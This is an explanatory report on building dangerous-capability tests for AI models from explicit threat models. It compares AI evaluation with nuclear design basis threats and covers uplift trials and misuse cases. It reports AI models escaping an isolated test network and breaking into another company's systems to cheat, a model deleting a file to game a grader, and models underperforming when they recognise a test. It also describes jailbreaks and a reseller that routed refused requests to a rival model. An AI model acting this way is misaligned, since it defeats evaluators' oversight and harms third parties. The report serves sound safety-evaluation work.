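# Deriving dangerous capability assessments from explicit threat models

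## What is a threat model, and how does it lead to a test?

A threat model is an explicit account of how a harm could happen. It specifies who would cause the harm, what they intend, what resources they start with, what steps they have to complete, what defences are in their way and what the outcome is if they succeed. Evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous abilities, use threat models to choose what to test and to work out what a result implies about risk.

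*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, gives a short example of a threat model. A small group of novices, none with more than an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, has about $15,000 and intends to synthesise a pathogen from the top tier of the US government's list of dangerous agents. Many such groups would fail at specialised laboratory technique, so an AI model that gave them expert advice on it, in terms they could follow, would be a concern. The example stops at synthesis. A complete threat model would also cover release, its consequences, and defences such as customer screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

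A threat model covers a family of cases, and a threat scenario is one case worked out in detail. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat model in which AI lets security experts build cyber weapons that only states could build before. In one scenario within it, a lone expert with a grudge attacks a nuclear reactor. The harm pathway is the ordered series of steps from intention to outcome.

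The actor in a threat model can be an AI system. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the safety document that accompanies the model) sets out a threat model in which AI systems with access to sensitive assets take harmful actions on their own. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar incident a month later, in which OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat on the test.

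Threat modelling comes from computer security. One early attempt to give it structure was Ed Amoroso's 1994 textbook, according to Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*. The textbook used attack trees, which are diagrams that start from an attacker's goal and branch into the ways of reaching it. In 1999 Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced STRIDE, a checklist of six types of threat, in an internal Microsoft paper called "The Threats to our Products". Microsoft later built threat modelling into the development process for all its products with significant security or privacy risks, according to *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008). Microsoft's engineers wanted to know how an attacker could harm their product, whereas AI developers mostly want to know how their product could help an attacker harm somebody else.

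Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, applied much of this thinking to AI models. They proposed two families of test: dangerous capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. This assumption is cautious and avoids much guesswork about intent, but evaluators must still work out which abilities would suffice, and for whom.

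### Skills and dangerous capabilities

An AI model can be extremely good at something alarming and still add almost no danger. CSIS gives the example of uranium enrichment. A model may explain the process well, but it doesn't supply centrifuges or fissile material, so even a perfect explanation brings an ordinary person hardly any closer to a bomb. A state that already has the scientists and industry could gain a good deal from the same explanation. On this view, a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible pathway to harm, which depends on what the actor already has.

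Two biology results show that a model's skill can be a poor guide to the danger it poses. In one study, which CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants did the physical work in a laboratory, and AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage task. The trial used models from mid-2025, and a trial of that size could miss a modest effect. Even so, AI did not improve the completion of laboratory work nearly as much as it improved written protocols.

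Both studies measured uplift, the improvement in an actor's performance that the AI model causes. Suppose 10 in 100 novices finish a laboratory exercise with a search engine, and 25 in 100 finish it when they also have the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. The counterfactual baseline is what the actor could do without the model under assessment, in this case 10 in 100. It should include every other tool within the actor's reach, including other AI models. If a freely downloadable model already lets 20 in 100 novices finish the exercise, the baseline is 20 and the new model's uplift falls to 5 points, though its capabilities haven't changed. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that comparisons need a shared baseline, which evaluators often find hard to establish.

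### From the story to the decision

A chain of inferences connects a threat model to a decision about an AI model:

causal story → hard step → sub-capability → proxy task → score → judgement about risk → decision

Each arrow can fail separately. Gekker and colleagues, who design cybersecurity tests, work backward through an example, starting with the decision because it sets the scope of everything before it. An official must decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed, and fears that it would let software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official is concerned with the next year and one jurisdiction, so a nuclear scenario is unnecessary if that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants.

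The official worries about insiders, meaning developers who work at the facility. The causal story has to be realistic, and there must not be a more likely story that everyone overlooked.

Insiders already know the facility and how to program, so AI help with either would change little. Their hard step is getting from the machine they are allowed to use to the rest of the network. Such a step is a bottleneck if most actors of this kind fail there and have no easy way around it. Which steps qualify is often a matter of expert opinion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds that where an attacker can choose among several routes, a bottleneck on one of them protects less than it would in a single chain of steps.

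Evaluators then need a **sub-capability**, a single skill narrow enough to test. In this example, it is writing code that spreads through a network without setting off standard security products. The test is relevant only if the step is hard because people lack that skill. If insiders fail because they lack access or nerve, a more skilful AI model won't help them.

Nobody can run the test on a working power station, so evaluators use a **proxy task**, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. Success at the proxy has to correlate with success at the dangerous task, and specialists dispute how often it does.

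The score must reflect only the ability being tested. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that recited the contents of a file it had never opened, because the puzzle and its solution were in the training data. In another case, evaluators graded a model on reproducing a file exactly. The model deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and got nearly full marks.

A score can also be too low. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools and further training to bring out a model's best performance. A model with safety training may refuse a virology question that it could answer, and an evaluator who records the refusal as a wrong answer underestimates the model's knowledge. Anthropic therefore used a version of Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards for its red-teaming (probing by experts) and uplift trials. Removing refusals may not be enough. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*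 raises the possibility that poor elicitation caused a dip in the uplift results of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, since a model that recognises a trial may underperform in it.

Someone has to judge what level of performance counts as dangerous, preferably before the test. In the insider example, the threshold is code that spreads and does damage 10% of the time. Most company policies are vaguer. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the large AI developers, notes that several members' thresholds depend on "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, terms with no agreed meaning. It recommends that developers base their judgement on several kinds of evidence together.

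**Decision.** The judgement has to go to someone with the authority to delay a release or add safeguards, and its consequences should be decided in advance.

A test result rules a capability out when it shows with high confidence that the model lacks it, and rules it in when it shows that the model has it. Which of these a test can do depends on how hard it is compared with the real step it stands for. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which human novices score 60%. Picking the right answer from a list is much easier than guiding someone through real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly cannot give that guidance, and the result rules the capability out. A score above 60% is only slight evidence of danger, since a model can answer the questions well and still be no help in a laboratory. To rule the capability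 in, evaluators need a test about as hard as the real step, such as a trial of whether novices with the model can complete a laboratory procedure that novices without it cannot.

Ruling out a dangerous capability gets harder as models improve, because they pass the easy tests first. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tasks than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The company had not shown that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons. But *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Ho and Berg, quotes it as saying that "clearly ruling out" the risk was not possible, and it switched on stricter safeguards as a precaution. Zhang reports that the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it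 is safe. He has a point about a system as a whole, since someone can always have missed a pathway, but the claim is too strong for a single ability. A weak model that fails an easy test after thorough elicitation does lack the ability.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5 covers every step from threat model to test. In one of its threat models, a well-resourced team wants to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon but lacks one of the few world-leading specialists it would need. The missing specialist is the bottleneck, so the sub-capability to test is standing in for one. In a harmless proxy task, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three pairs included a specialist in plant disease and three did not. Two of the three generalist pairs scored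 higher than all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Six pairs is a small sample, and they produced only written plans. Still, the result pointed towards danger, and Anthropic called it the strongest such signal from any single evaluation. The company judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold because the model was weak at open-ended ideation and at recovering from critical errors, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Even so, it restricted frontier biology research in the public version, Claude Fable 5, and planned to open those abilities only to vetted users. Risk judgements can also change for reasons other than test scores. In the system card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from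 "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published in April 2025, sorts the industry's assessment methods into three kinds, which differ in how much of the threat model has to be correct.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that evaluators have already judged. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) than a model that was safe to release without safeguards, evaluators can clear it, often within days. If it performs about as well as a model that needed safeguards, it can be released with the same safeguards. Evaluators need a correct earlier judgement and benchmarks whose scores rise and fall with the abilities that matter,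 but they don't need to know which step on the pathway is hard. Because they rely on the earlier judgement, any mistake in the old threat model carries over to the new release.

The method doesn't work at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to compare with. Anthropic could rely on a more capable predecessor when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 might dramatically speed up research, but it had to examine Mythos 5 directly. Benchmarks can also miss a new kind of ability, so a model that has learned to help with physical laboratory work may warrant a thorough assessment even if its general scores are below the frontier.

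A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model has the ability that experts believe would remove a hard step. If experts think novices are held back by a lack of laboratory skill, evaluators test whether the model can get novices through laboratory protocols. If the model clearly fails, that is evidence that the barrier would remain even if everyone had access to the model. Evaluators often set the threshold at human expert performance because they assume that novices with well below expert ability pose no great risk.

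This kind of test depends on the threat model more than the other two do. If the experts chose the wrong step, a model can fail the test and still help an attacker in ways that nobody examined. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that evaluators usually test one model at a time, while an attacker could combine ideas from one model with implementation details from another to get past a step that neither model could handle alone. A model that fails with today's tools may also pass with tools released a few months later.

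A threat simulation assessment runs a long stretch of a scenario under safe conditions. For misuse by people, novices attempt a sequence of harmless stand-in steps, some with the model and some without, and the difference in their success is the uplift. If the threat is an AI system acting on its own, the model might try to find and exploit weaknesses in a test network without human guidance. Evaluators do not have to guess which step is the bottleneck, because a step that stops people in reality should also stop them in the trial. This is the most direct measure of the three, but it can overstate the risk because the organisers give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find alone. A small trial can also miss a real effect because of noise.

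The Frontier Model Forum describes the three as a rough sequence: relative assessment for models behind the frontier, bottleneck assessment for models that relative assessment cannot clear, and simulation when no identifiable bottleneck remains. Developers often run them in parallel. Simulations are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically to gauge the state of the field, not for every release. They also depend more visibly on the choice of actor than the other kinds, because organisers have to recruit people to play the part, and a trial with novices is a poor guide to what a trained chemist could do with the same model.

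## How do nuclear security planners choose the attacker they must stop?

Governments decide how strong an attack a nuclear power plant's armed guards must be able to beat. They set this out in a design basis threat, the official description of the attacker that a protected facility must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, wrote its first one in the late 1970s, so planners have had almost fifty years to learn what goes wrong when they write a threat model and test against it.

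The US rule 10 CFR 73.1 (*Purpose and scope* in the eCFR) gives a public outline of the attackers that nuclear plants must be prepared to stop. The attackers have military training, are willing to kill or be killed, and know which equipment to destroy. They carry explosives and automatic weapons with silencers. They may arrive by land or water, in one group or in several that use different entrances. They have help from someone inside, who may be passive (passing on information) or active (disabling alarms, opening doors, joining the fight). Plants must also prepare for vehicle bombs on land and water, and for a cyber attack. A nearly identical list applies to the theft of material that could be used in a nuclear weapon.

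The rule gives no numbers. The NRC sends the number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bomb to plant owners in a restricted document. An attacker who knew how many people a plant had prepared for could bring more.

### From intelligence to a written attacker

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes the standard method in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, non-binding guidance published in 2021. The method has two stages, and planners ask different questions in each.

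The first stage is a national threat assessment. Intelligence services, police, the armed forces, customs officers and the nuclear regulator pool what they know about people who might attack. For each possible adversary they record motive, group size, weapons, tools, money, planning and computer skills, knowledge of the target, willingness to die and the chance of recruiting an insider. They include credible abilities that nobody has demonstrated yet. They don't write attack scenarios at this stage.

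In the second stage, the authority that the government has put in charge turns the assessment into a design basis threat:

1. It screens out adversaries who lack the ability or the motive to cause an unacceptable release of radiation.
2. It groups the remaining adversaries into types and describes each type.
3. It adjusts the descriptions for policy reasons, including cost.
4. It tailors them to particular sites or transport routes.
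5. It takes comments from other agencies and affected parties, then settles the text.

Under the IAEA's rules, planners should not drop an adversary because the existing guards would stop them, since an operator might later remove those guards if nothing in the design basis threat required them. Planners also should not simply combine the worst features of every group, because the combination has to be one that could occur in a real adversary.

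In the third step, officials usually assume a more capable attacker to leave a margin for what they don't know, though cost can lead them to assume a less capable one. The IAEA openly accepts both adjustments. A design basis threat is therefore partly a forecast and partly a decision about how much protection to buy.

### Attackers above the threshold

Choosing the design basis threat also divides responsibility between the operator and the state. The IAEA advises each government to set a level of adversary ability above which the state, rather than the operator, has the main duty to respond. The operator may still have to help or to limit the damage. Officials can leave an attacker out of the design basis threat and still think such an attack is possible.

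American nuclear plants have never had to defend themselves against an "enemy of the United States". The Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), wrote that exemption in 1967. According to NRC officials, it was thinking of a possible Cuban attack on a Florida plant. When the NRC's commissioners revised the threat that plants must defend against in 2003, they judged that private guards cannot reasonably defend against everything, and that attacks from the air were primarily the federal government's responsibility. The later public rule kept this division, covering attacks by land, water and the internet but not by air, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*.

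This arrangement works only if someone is prepared for threats above the threshold. If a weapon is too powerful for the guards and no police or military unit is close enough to deal with it, then in practice nobody is defending against it.

### Designing and testing the defence

Under what the IAEA calls a performance-based approach, the regulator gives the operator the design basis threat, and the operator works out attack scenarios for its own site. Each scenario specifies the route, how long each barrier delays the attackers and how likely the sensors are to detect them. Suppose attackers need six minutes from the first alarm to reach a vital pump and guards need four to get into position, which leaves two minutes to spare. If the attackers have a cutting tool that saves them three minutes, they reach the pump a minute before the guards are in position, even though every fence and camera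 works as designed. This is why the list of tools and skills in the design basis threat matters so much.

For less dangerous material, the IAEA suggests a method that takes fewer resources, in which the regulator writes a more general description of the attacker, designs the protective measures itself and orders operators to install them.

The NRC has tested plants with mock attacks, called force-on-force inspections, since 1991. A professional team tries to reach a "target set", the smallest group of equipment whose destruction would cause a release of radiation. The team is limited to the number of people, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, observed three of these inspections for its report *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). At one plant, attackers got into the protected area in all three exercises and reached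 their targets in two, though it was unclear whether the guards had already "killed" them. Guards in a real attack would not know how many attackers were still to come, but in two exercises they left their outer posts, and a gap in the perimeter, once they had accounted for as many attackers as the design basis threat contains.

The owner spent another $37 million in six months, and the guards then defended the plant adequately in a second inspection. So the mock attack had revealed real weaknesses. But the guards had also become familiar with the test, and at one inspection a lapse in secrecy may have let them learn the scenario in advance.

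### Who decided what was affordable

Nuclear Engineering International reports that the American design basis threat in the 1990s was three attackers and one passive insider. The plot of 11 September 2001 involved nearly 20 people who were willing to die. In April 2003 the NRC raised the number of attackers but kept it below 20, added weapons and increased the size of the vehicle bomb. Its staff based the number on the size of known terrorist cells and judged that several cells would not necessarily attack one plant. Intelligence officials the GAO interviewed had no information contradicting this, but they stressed how little anybody knew.

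By the industry's count, security improvements after the 2001 attacks cost over $1.2 billion. The GAO called the NRC's process "generally logical and well defined", and its main complaint was about how the process handled industry comments. In January 2003, NRC staff sent a draft to the industry and other interested parties while still analysing the intelligence. The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, objected to several items. It wrote that defending against one weapon would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. The staff then removed a number of the weapons it had objected to and cut the vehicle bomb to the size the institute had proposed. The commissioners removed two more weapons, although the staff had found one in weapons caches inside the United States and seen the other in captured terrorist training videos.

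NRC officials told the GAO that the staff made the changes because of further analysis of intelligence and the reasonableness of the defences required. The GAO found that the process "created the appearance" that the industry's view of what it could feasibly defend against had shaped the threat, but did not accuse the officials of giving in. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, took the same report as proof of "inappropriate influence".

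Brian's reading goes further than the evidence. The staff's threat still included an insider who joins in the violence, although the industry put the cost of defending against one at $2 million to $8 million per site plus $5 million a year. The commissioners later let plants reduce the likelihood of such an insider by vetting and monitoring employees. Still, intelligence alone probably doesn't explain the omissions, because the Department of Energy had similar intelligence on the size of terrorist groups and its design basis threat for comparable facilities included weapons that the NRC left out.

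The NRC could legitimately consider cost, as the IAEA's third step shows, but it mixed cost into its estimate of the threat. As a result, nobody outside could tell which changes reflected new facts about terrorists and which reflected the cost of defenses. NRC officials said they had done both at once to save time. They later told the GAO that another branch would handle industry comments, and only after the threat analysts had given senior managers an initial assessment. The GAO also wanted written criteria for what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against. Officials objected that detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion, but criteria are meant to do that.

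The argument about cost is now about how plants defend themselves, since the latest proposal would leave the design basis threat unchanged. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed to drop the minimum of ten armed responders per site and to let plants rely on police and other outside forces for part of their defence, or for all of it with prior approval. As recently as January 2025, the NRC had interpreted its rules to mean that a plant could not count on police help. The agency estimates that the changes would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, objects in UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that local police may arrive late and lack the training to fight modern terrorists.

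His objection is testable, but the mock attacks that the GAO described did not directly test outside forces. In April 2026 the commissioners decided that plants will run these exercises after 2028 while NRC staff observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC will still pick the target, but it will stop labelling results "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, argues that plants know their own buildings best and that people learn more when the exercises aren't scored. He may be right, but if a plant replaces guards with police and nobody records whether the attackers won, the public will have little reason to believe that the plant can still stop the same threat.

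### Attackers who choose

A risk analyst can treat a pump failure as a random event, but an attacker can choose to strike when the backup is weakest. In 2008 a committee of the US National Academies criticised the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment for missing this difference. The department used an event tree, a branching diagram with a probability on each branch, and assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use, as if they were random events. The committee's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, recommended models of intelligent adversaries who observe American defences and pursue their own goals.

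In an example with invented numbers, an attacker has two routes, A and B, and the defender can either guard A heavily or guard both moderately. The random model assumes the attacker picks each route half the time, while the thinking attacker takes whichever route is more likely to work.

| Defence | Success by route A | Success by route B | Random attacker succeeds | Thinking attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
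| None | 40% | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| Guard A heavily | 5% | 30% | 17.5% | 30% |
| Guard both moderately | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The random model favours guarding A heavily. Against a thinking attacker, that defence does ten percentage points worse than the other, because the attacker moves to B. The random model therefore ranks the two defences in the wrong order.

Real attackers fall somewhere between the two columns. They may misjudge the defences or have skills that suit only one route, and keeping the design basis threat secret helps prevent them from learning about the defences. A design basis threat covers part of the problem by fixing the attackers' resources while leaving them several ways in. It doesn't cover a group that brings a weapon missing from the list or switches from the nuclear plant to a less protected target.

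### What carries over to AI

Some of this transfers to AI assessment with little change. Evaluators can describe the attacker in writing before they test, give that attacker a believable combination of skills and resources, and record whom they left out and why. AI developers' threat actor profiles already do part of this. The rule against counting existing guards closely parallels testing models without their safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This testing matters because a company may later loosen the safeguards, or a user may get around them.

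The GAO's complaint also applies to AI companies, and more strongly. The NRC defines the threat, and plant owners can only comment on it. An AI company often writes the threat model, runs the test and pays for any safeguards the result requires, so it has to keep its estimate of the danger separate from the cost of acting on it, without a regulator in between. Outside review is one way to help keep the two separate.

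Planners at a nuclear plant can work backward from the targets because the plant has a fence and a short list of equipment that attackers must reach. This method does not transfer to general-purpose models, which have no such list. Someone can use a model against a hospital network one day and a bank the next, and the developer has never met the people defending them. An attacker whom one model refuses can also turn to another, which is route B in the table, so a developer that measures only its own model's refusals addresses only route A.

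A nuclear plant that can defeat a large, well-armed team can usually defeat a smaller one, so planning for one strong attacker covers many weaker ones. Testing only the strongest attacker doesn't work for assessing how much an AI model helps attackers. A novice gets stuck at different steps than a trained chemist, so finding that a model gives the chemist little help doesn't show that it would give the novice little help.

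The closest match to nuclear security is the AI company's own security. The files that hold a model's learned parameters sit on known computers behind known defences, and thieves have to reach them. To protect them, a company could use a design basis threat almost as the IAEA describes it, including the threshold above which the company needs the government's help.

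## Which attackers should a test assume, and what do they already have?

Nuclear regulators can plan around a single strong attacker, but AI evaluators have to describe several. They do this with actor profiles, which list what each attacker has before using the AI model: training, money, time, equipment, helpers, materials, risk tolerance and access to other AI models.

CSIS pictures the attacker on a ladder leading to a gate, the point at which the harm becomes feasible. The attacker's existing resources are rungs already in place, and an AI model adds some of the missing ones. Two extra rungs let an attacker who was two short reach the gate but hardly help one who was twenty short.

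An attacker with enough time can make up for missing training. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They argue that safety assessments rely too much on the barrier of tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain only by practice. One case is weak evidence of how many others could do the same, but a two-day trial with volunteers is unlikely to include anyone as persistent as he was.

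Time also affects what kind of help an attacker needs. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would work for months and ask dozens of questions. It therefore worries most about jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that work reliably and repeatedly. It admits that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone.

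Anthropic left radiological and nuclear weapons out of that analysis because a shortage of materials holds their makers back more than a lack of knowledge does. Risk tolerance also matters, because an attacker who buys a jailbreak on the black market is more likely to be detected. This is one reason Anthropic considers that route unlikely.

An AI model can also replace human helpers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a weapons team in northern Yemen ran several copies of Claude at once. One wrote guidance software, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The team already had the hardware and knew how to use it, and Claude did the work of software engineers. The team test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

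Five kinds of actor cover most of the cases that evaluators discuss:

| Actor | Usually has | Usually lacks | Who can play the part in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Time, a computer, perhaps a science degree | Laboratory practice, suppliers, anyone to ask | Graduates without specialist training |
| Trained expert | Deep skill in one field, a legitimate laboratory | Skill in neighbouring fields, trusted helpers | People with doctorates in the field |
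| Organised group | Money and several pairs of hands | One or two key specialists | Small mixed teams working for days |
| State | Institutes, materials, protection from the police | A few very rare experts | Leading specialists, as a yardstick |
| AI system acting alone | Speed, broad skill, the access its operators gave it | Hands, and any access they withheld | The model itself, in a sealed network |

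The AI system fits the profile badly because it has no savings and prison does not deter it. Anthropic uses three other conditions: people rely on the system heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it can pursue a goal on its own and hide what it is doing. Testing the model can settle only the last, because the other two depend on how much work and access a company has given the system.

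### Anthropic's two weapons profiles

Anthropic uses two threat models for chemical and biological weapons, and each led to a different test. CB-1 covers individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a known weapon. CB-2 covers a better-resourced team that wants to develop a novel weapon, which could do far more damage than COVID-19 did.

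In the CB-1 trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but no Anthropic models, and the other participants had a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group's plans 25% on average. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much, and plans written with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. Anthropic had set its alarm threshold at 2.8 times the control score. All the participants with Opus 4 still made critical errors. A control group with access to a rival company's model would probably have scored higher, making the ratio smaller.

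For CB-2, Anthropic recruited people with doctorates. In one trial, they worked out protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, which were scored by their number of critical failures. An average of 1.8 or more would rule the capability out, and participants using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 5.6. Counting errors suits experts better than taking the ratio of aided to unaided scores, because experts can write much of a good plan unaided, which limits how high the ratio can go.

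The attacker's profile also determines how much elicitation is realistic. A novice probably types questions into a chat window, but a state might steal the model's files and retrain it. Anthropic removed some dangerous material from Opus 4.6's training data, and says a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo this with further training. Testing the model as released could therefore underestimate the capabilities that thief would have.

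The attacker's budget raises the same problem. In one test of Claude Mythos 5.1, a task in designing RNA sequences, the human competitors had two to three hours. The model had a graphics processor, up to two hours of tool use and one million tokens (fragments of text), which would cost about $50. Outside reviewers estimated in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They still agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. But a weapons programme would almost certainly spend more than $50, so a test meant to represent one should show how the score changes as the budget grows.

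Anthropic has since changed its criterion for CB-2. In February it judged that Opus 4.6 could not give well-resourced actors uplift towards novel weapons, but admitted that it had no detailed account of which kinds of help would matter most. The current definition depends on whether the model can substitute for a world-leading specialist that a team lacks.

The new wording is easier to test because it names a bottleneck, but it also requires more than uplift. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, yet places it below CB-2.

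It is still unclear what score would meet the CB-2 threshold. In the tests of Mythos 5.2, released in November, graders gave no expert team's plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. They also estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have changed that conclusion. He is right that it is hard to hold a company to a threshold without a number.

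OpenAI made a similar distinction in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Its "High" level covers a model that gives novices with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating known threats. Its "Critical" level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that can complete the whole process without people. For the High level, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. That fixed baseline keeps measured uplift from shrinking just because rival models have improved, but it no longer describes what a real attacker could do without the model.

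Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of September 2025, had one level for this kind of uplift, covering actors with low to medium resources. A trial with novices alone would test only the bottom of that range. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that all three companies and xAI say their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

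### The same score for two attackers

Suppose a model produces a workable plan in 70% of attempts on a proxy task. The invented numbers below compare a novice with a trained team, assuming both simply use the model's plan.

| | Novice | Trained team |
|---|---|---|
| Workable plan without the model | 5% | 60% |
| Workable plan with the model | 70% | 70% |
| Success at everything after the plan | 2% | 50% |
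| Whole pathway without the model | 0.1% | 30% |
| Whole pathway with the model | 1.4% | 35% |

The model raises the team's chance of success by 5 percentage points and the novice's by 1.3, although the novice's chance rises fourteenfold and the team's by only about a sixth. If both would do the same damage, the model adds more expected harm through novices only if they make more than about four times as many attempts as trained teams do.

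If a free rival model already produces a workable plan 60% of the time, the novice's baseline for the whole pathway rises to 1.2%, and the new model adds only 0.2 points. The team could already plan that well, so its gain is still 5 points. A test that measures uplift against the internet alone will therefore overstate the danger from novices much more than the danger from experts.

A model's performance can also vary with the user. When specialists in biological and chemical defence worked with Mythos 5.1, they rated the resulting catastrophic scenarios as largely feasible. Anthropic's own science fellows, working from similar instructions, produced plans that were only marginally feasible. The fellows found that they needed their own expertise to frame questions well, and errors tended to go uncorrected when users didn't know enough to challenge the model. The specialists were rating scenarios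 they had steered themselves, which may have inflated their ratings.

The gap between different kinds of expert seems to be closing faster. In the crop-defence exercise for Mythos 5.1, two teams with plant disease specialists only narrowly outscored three teams of general microbiologists, and graders couldn't reliably tell whose work was whose. All five biologists had doctorates, though, so the exercise provides evidence about teams that lack one specialist but little about novices.

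### What trained scientists did with Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation of the cases.

In one case, a reseller platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Some of the work concerned making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, and the operator was back within days.

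Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards on the stronger models confined this person to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic judged to have given mainly clerical help. In a third case, a customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The last two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and the safeguards mostly did not block them. Anthropic had built those safeguards to keep novices away from known catastrophic weapons, but this was expert work on new compounds with possible medical uses.

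Intent is hard to record in a profile of people like these, because the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and the person doing it may not know which. Anthropic cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers believed their work was basic or defensive science. The harmful intent may belong to whoever runs the programme, and the person asking the AI model may have nothing to hide.

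The cases don't show that novices are a minor threat. Anthropic chose the most notable activity it had found, not a typical sample. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, where one would expect trained scientists. That search found about 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science. Novices whom safeguards stop at the first question also leave little activity to investigate.

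They also don't measure uplift. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a scientist time, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the research would have gone ahead without Claude.

Novice trials leave out people who are already trying to use these models. A trial in which graduates plan how to acquire a known pathogen can't show whether a virologist would choose better experiments with the model's help. The reseller platform is also a reason to let control groups use other AI models, since its customers had another model to fall back on.

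In cybercrime, where attackers need no laboratory, the distinction between types of attacker has blurred further. Anthropic found individuals working alone to run campaigns against many victims that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, and it no longer treats an attack's sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind it. Attacker profiles based on the assumption that one person can't do a team's work will go out of date sooner in cybercrime than in biology.

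### The many or the capable

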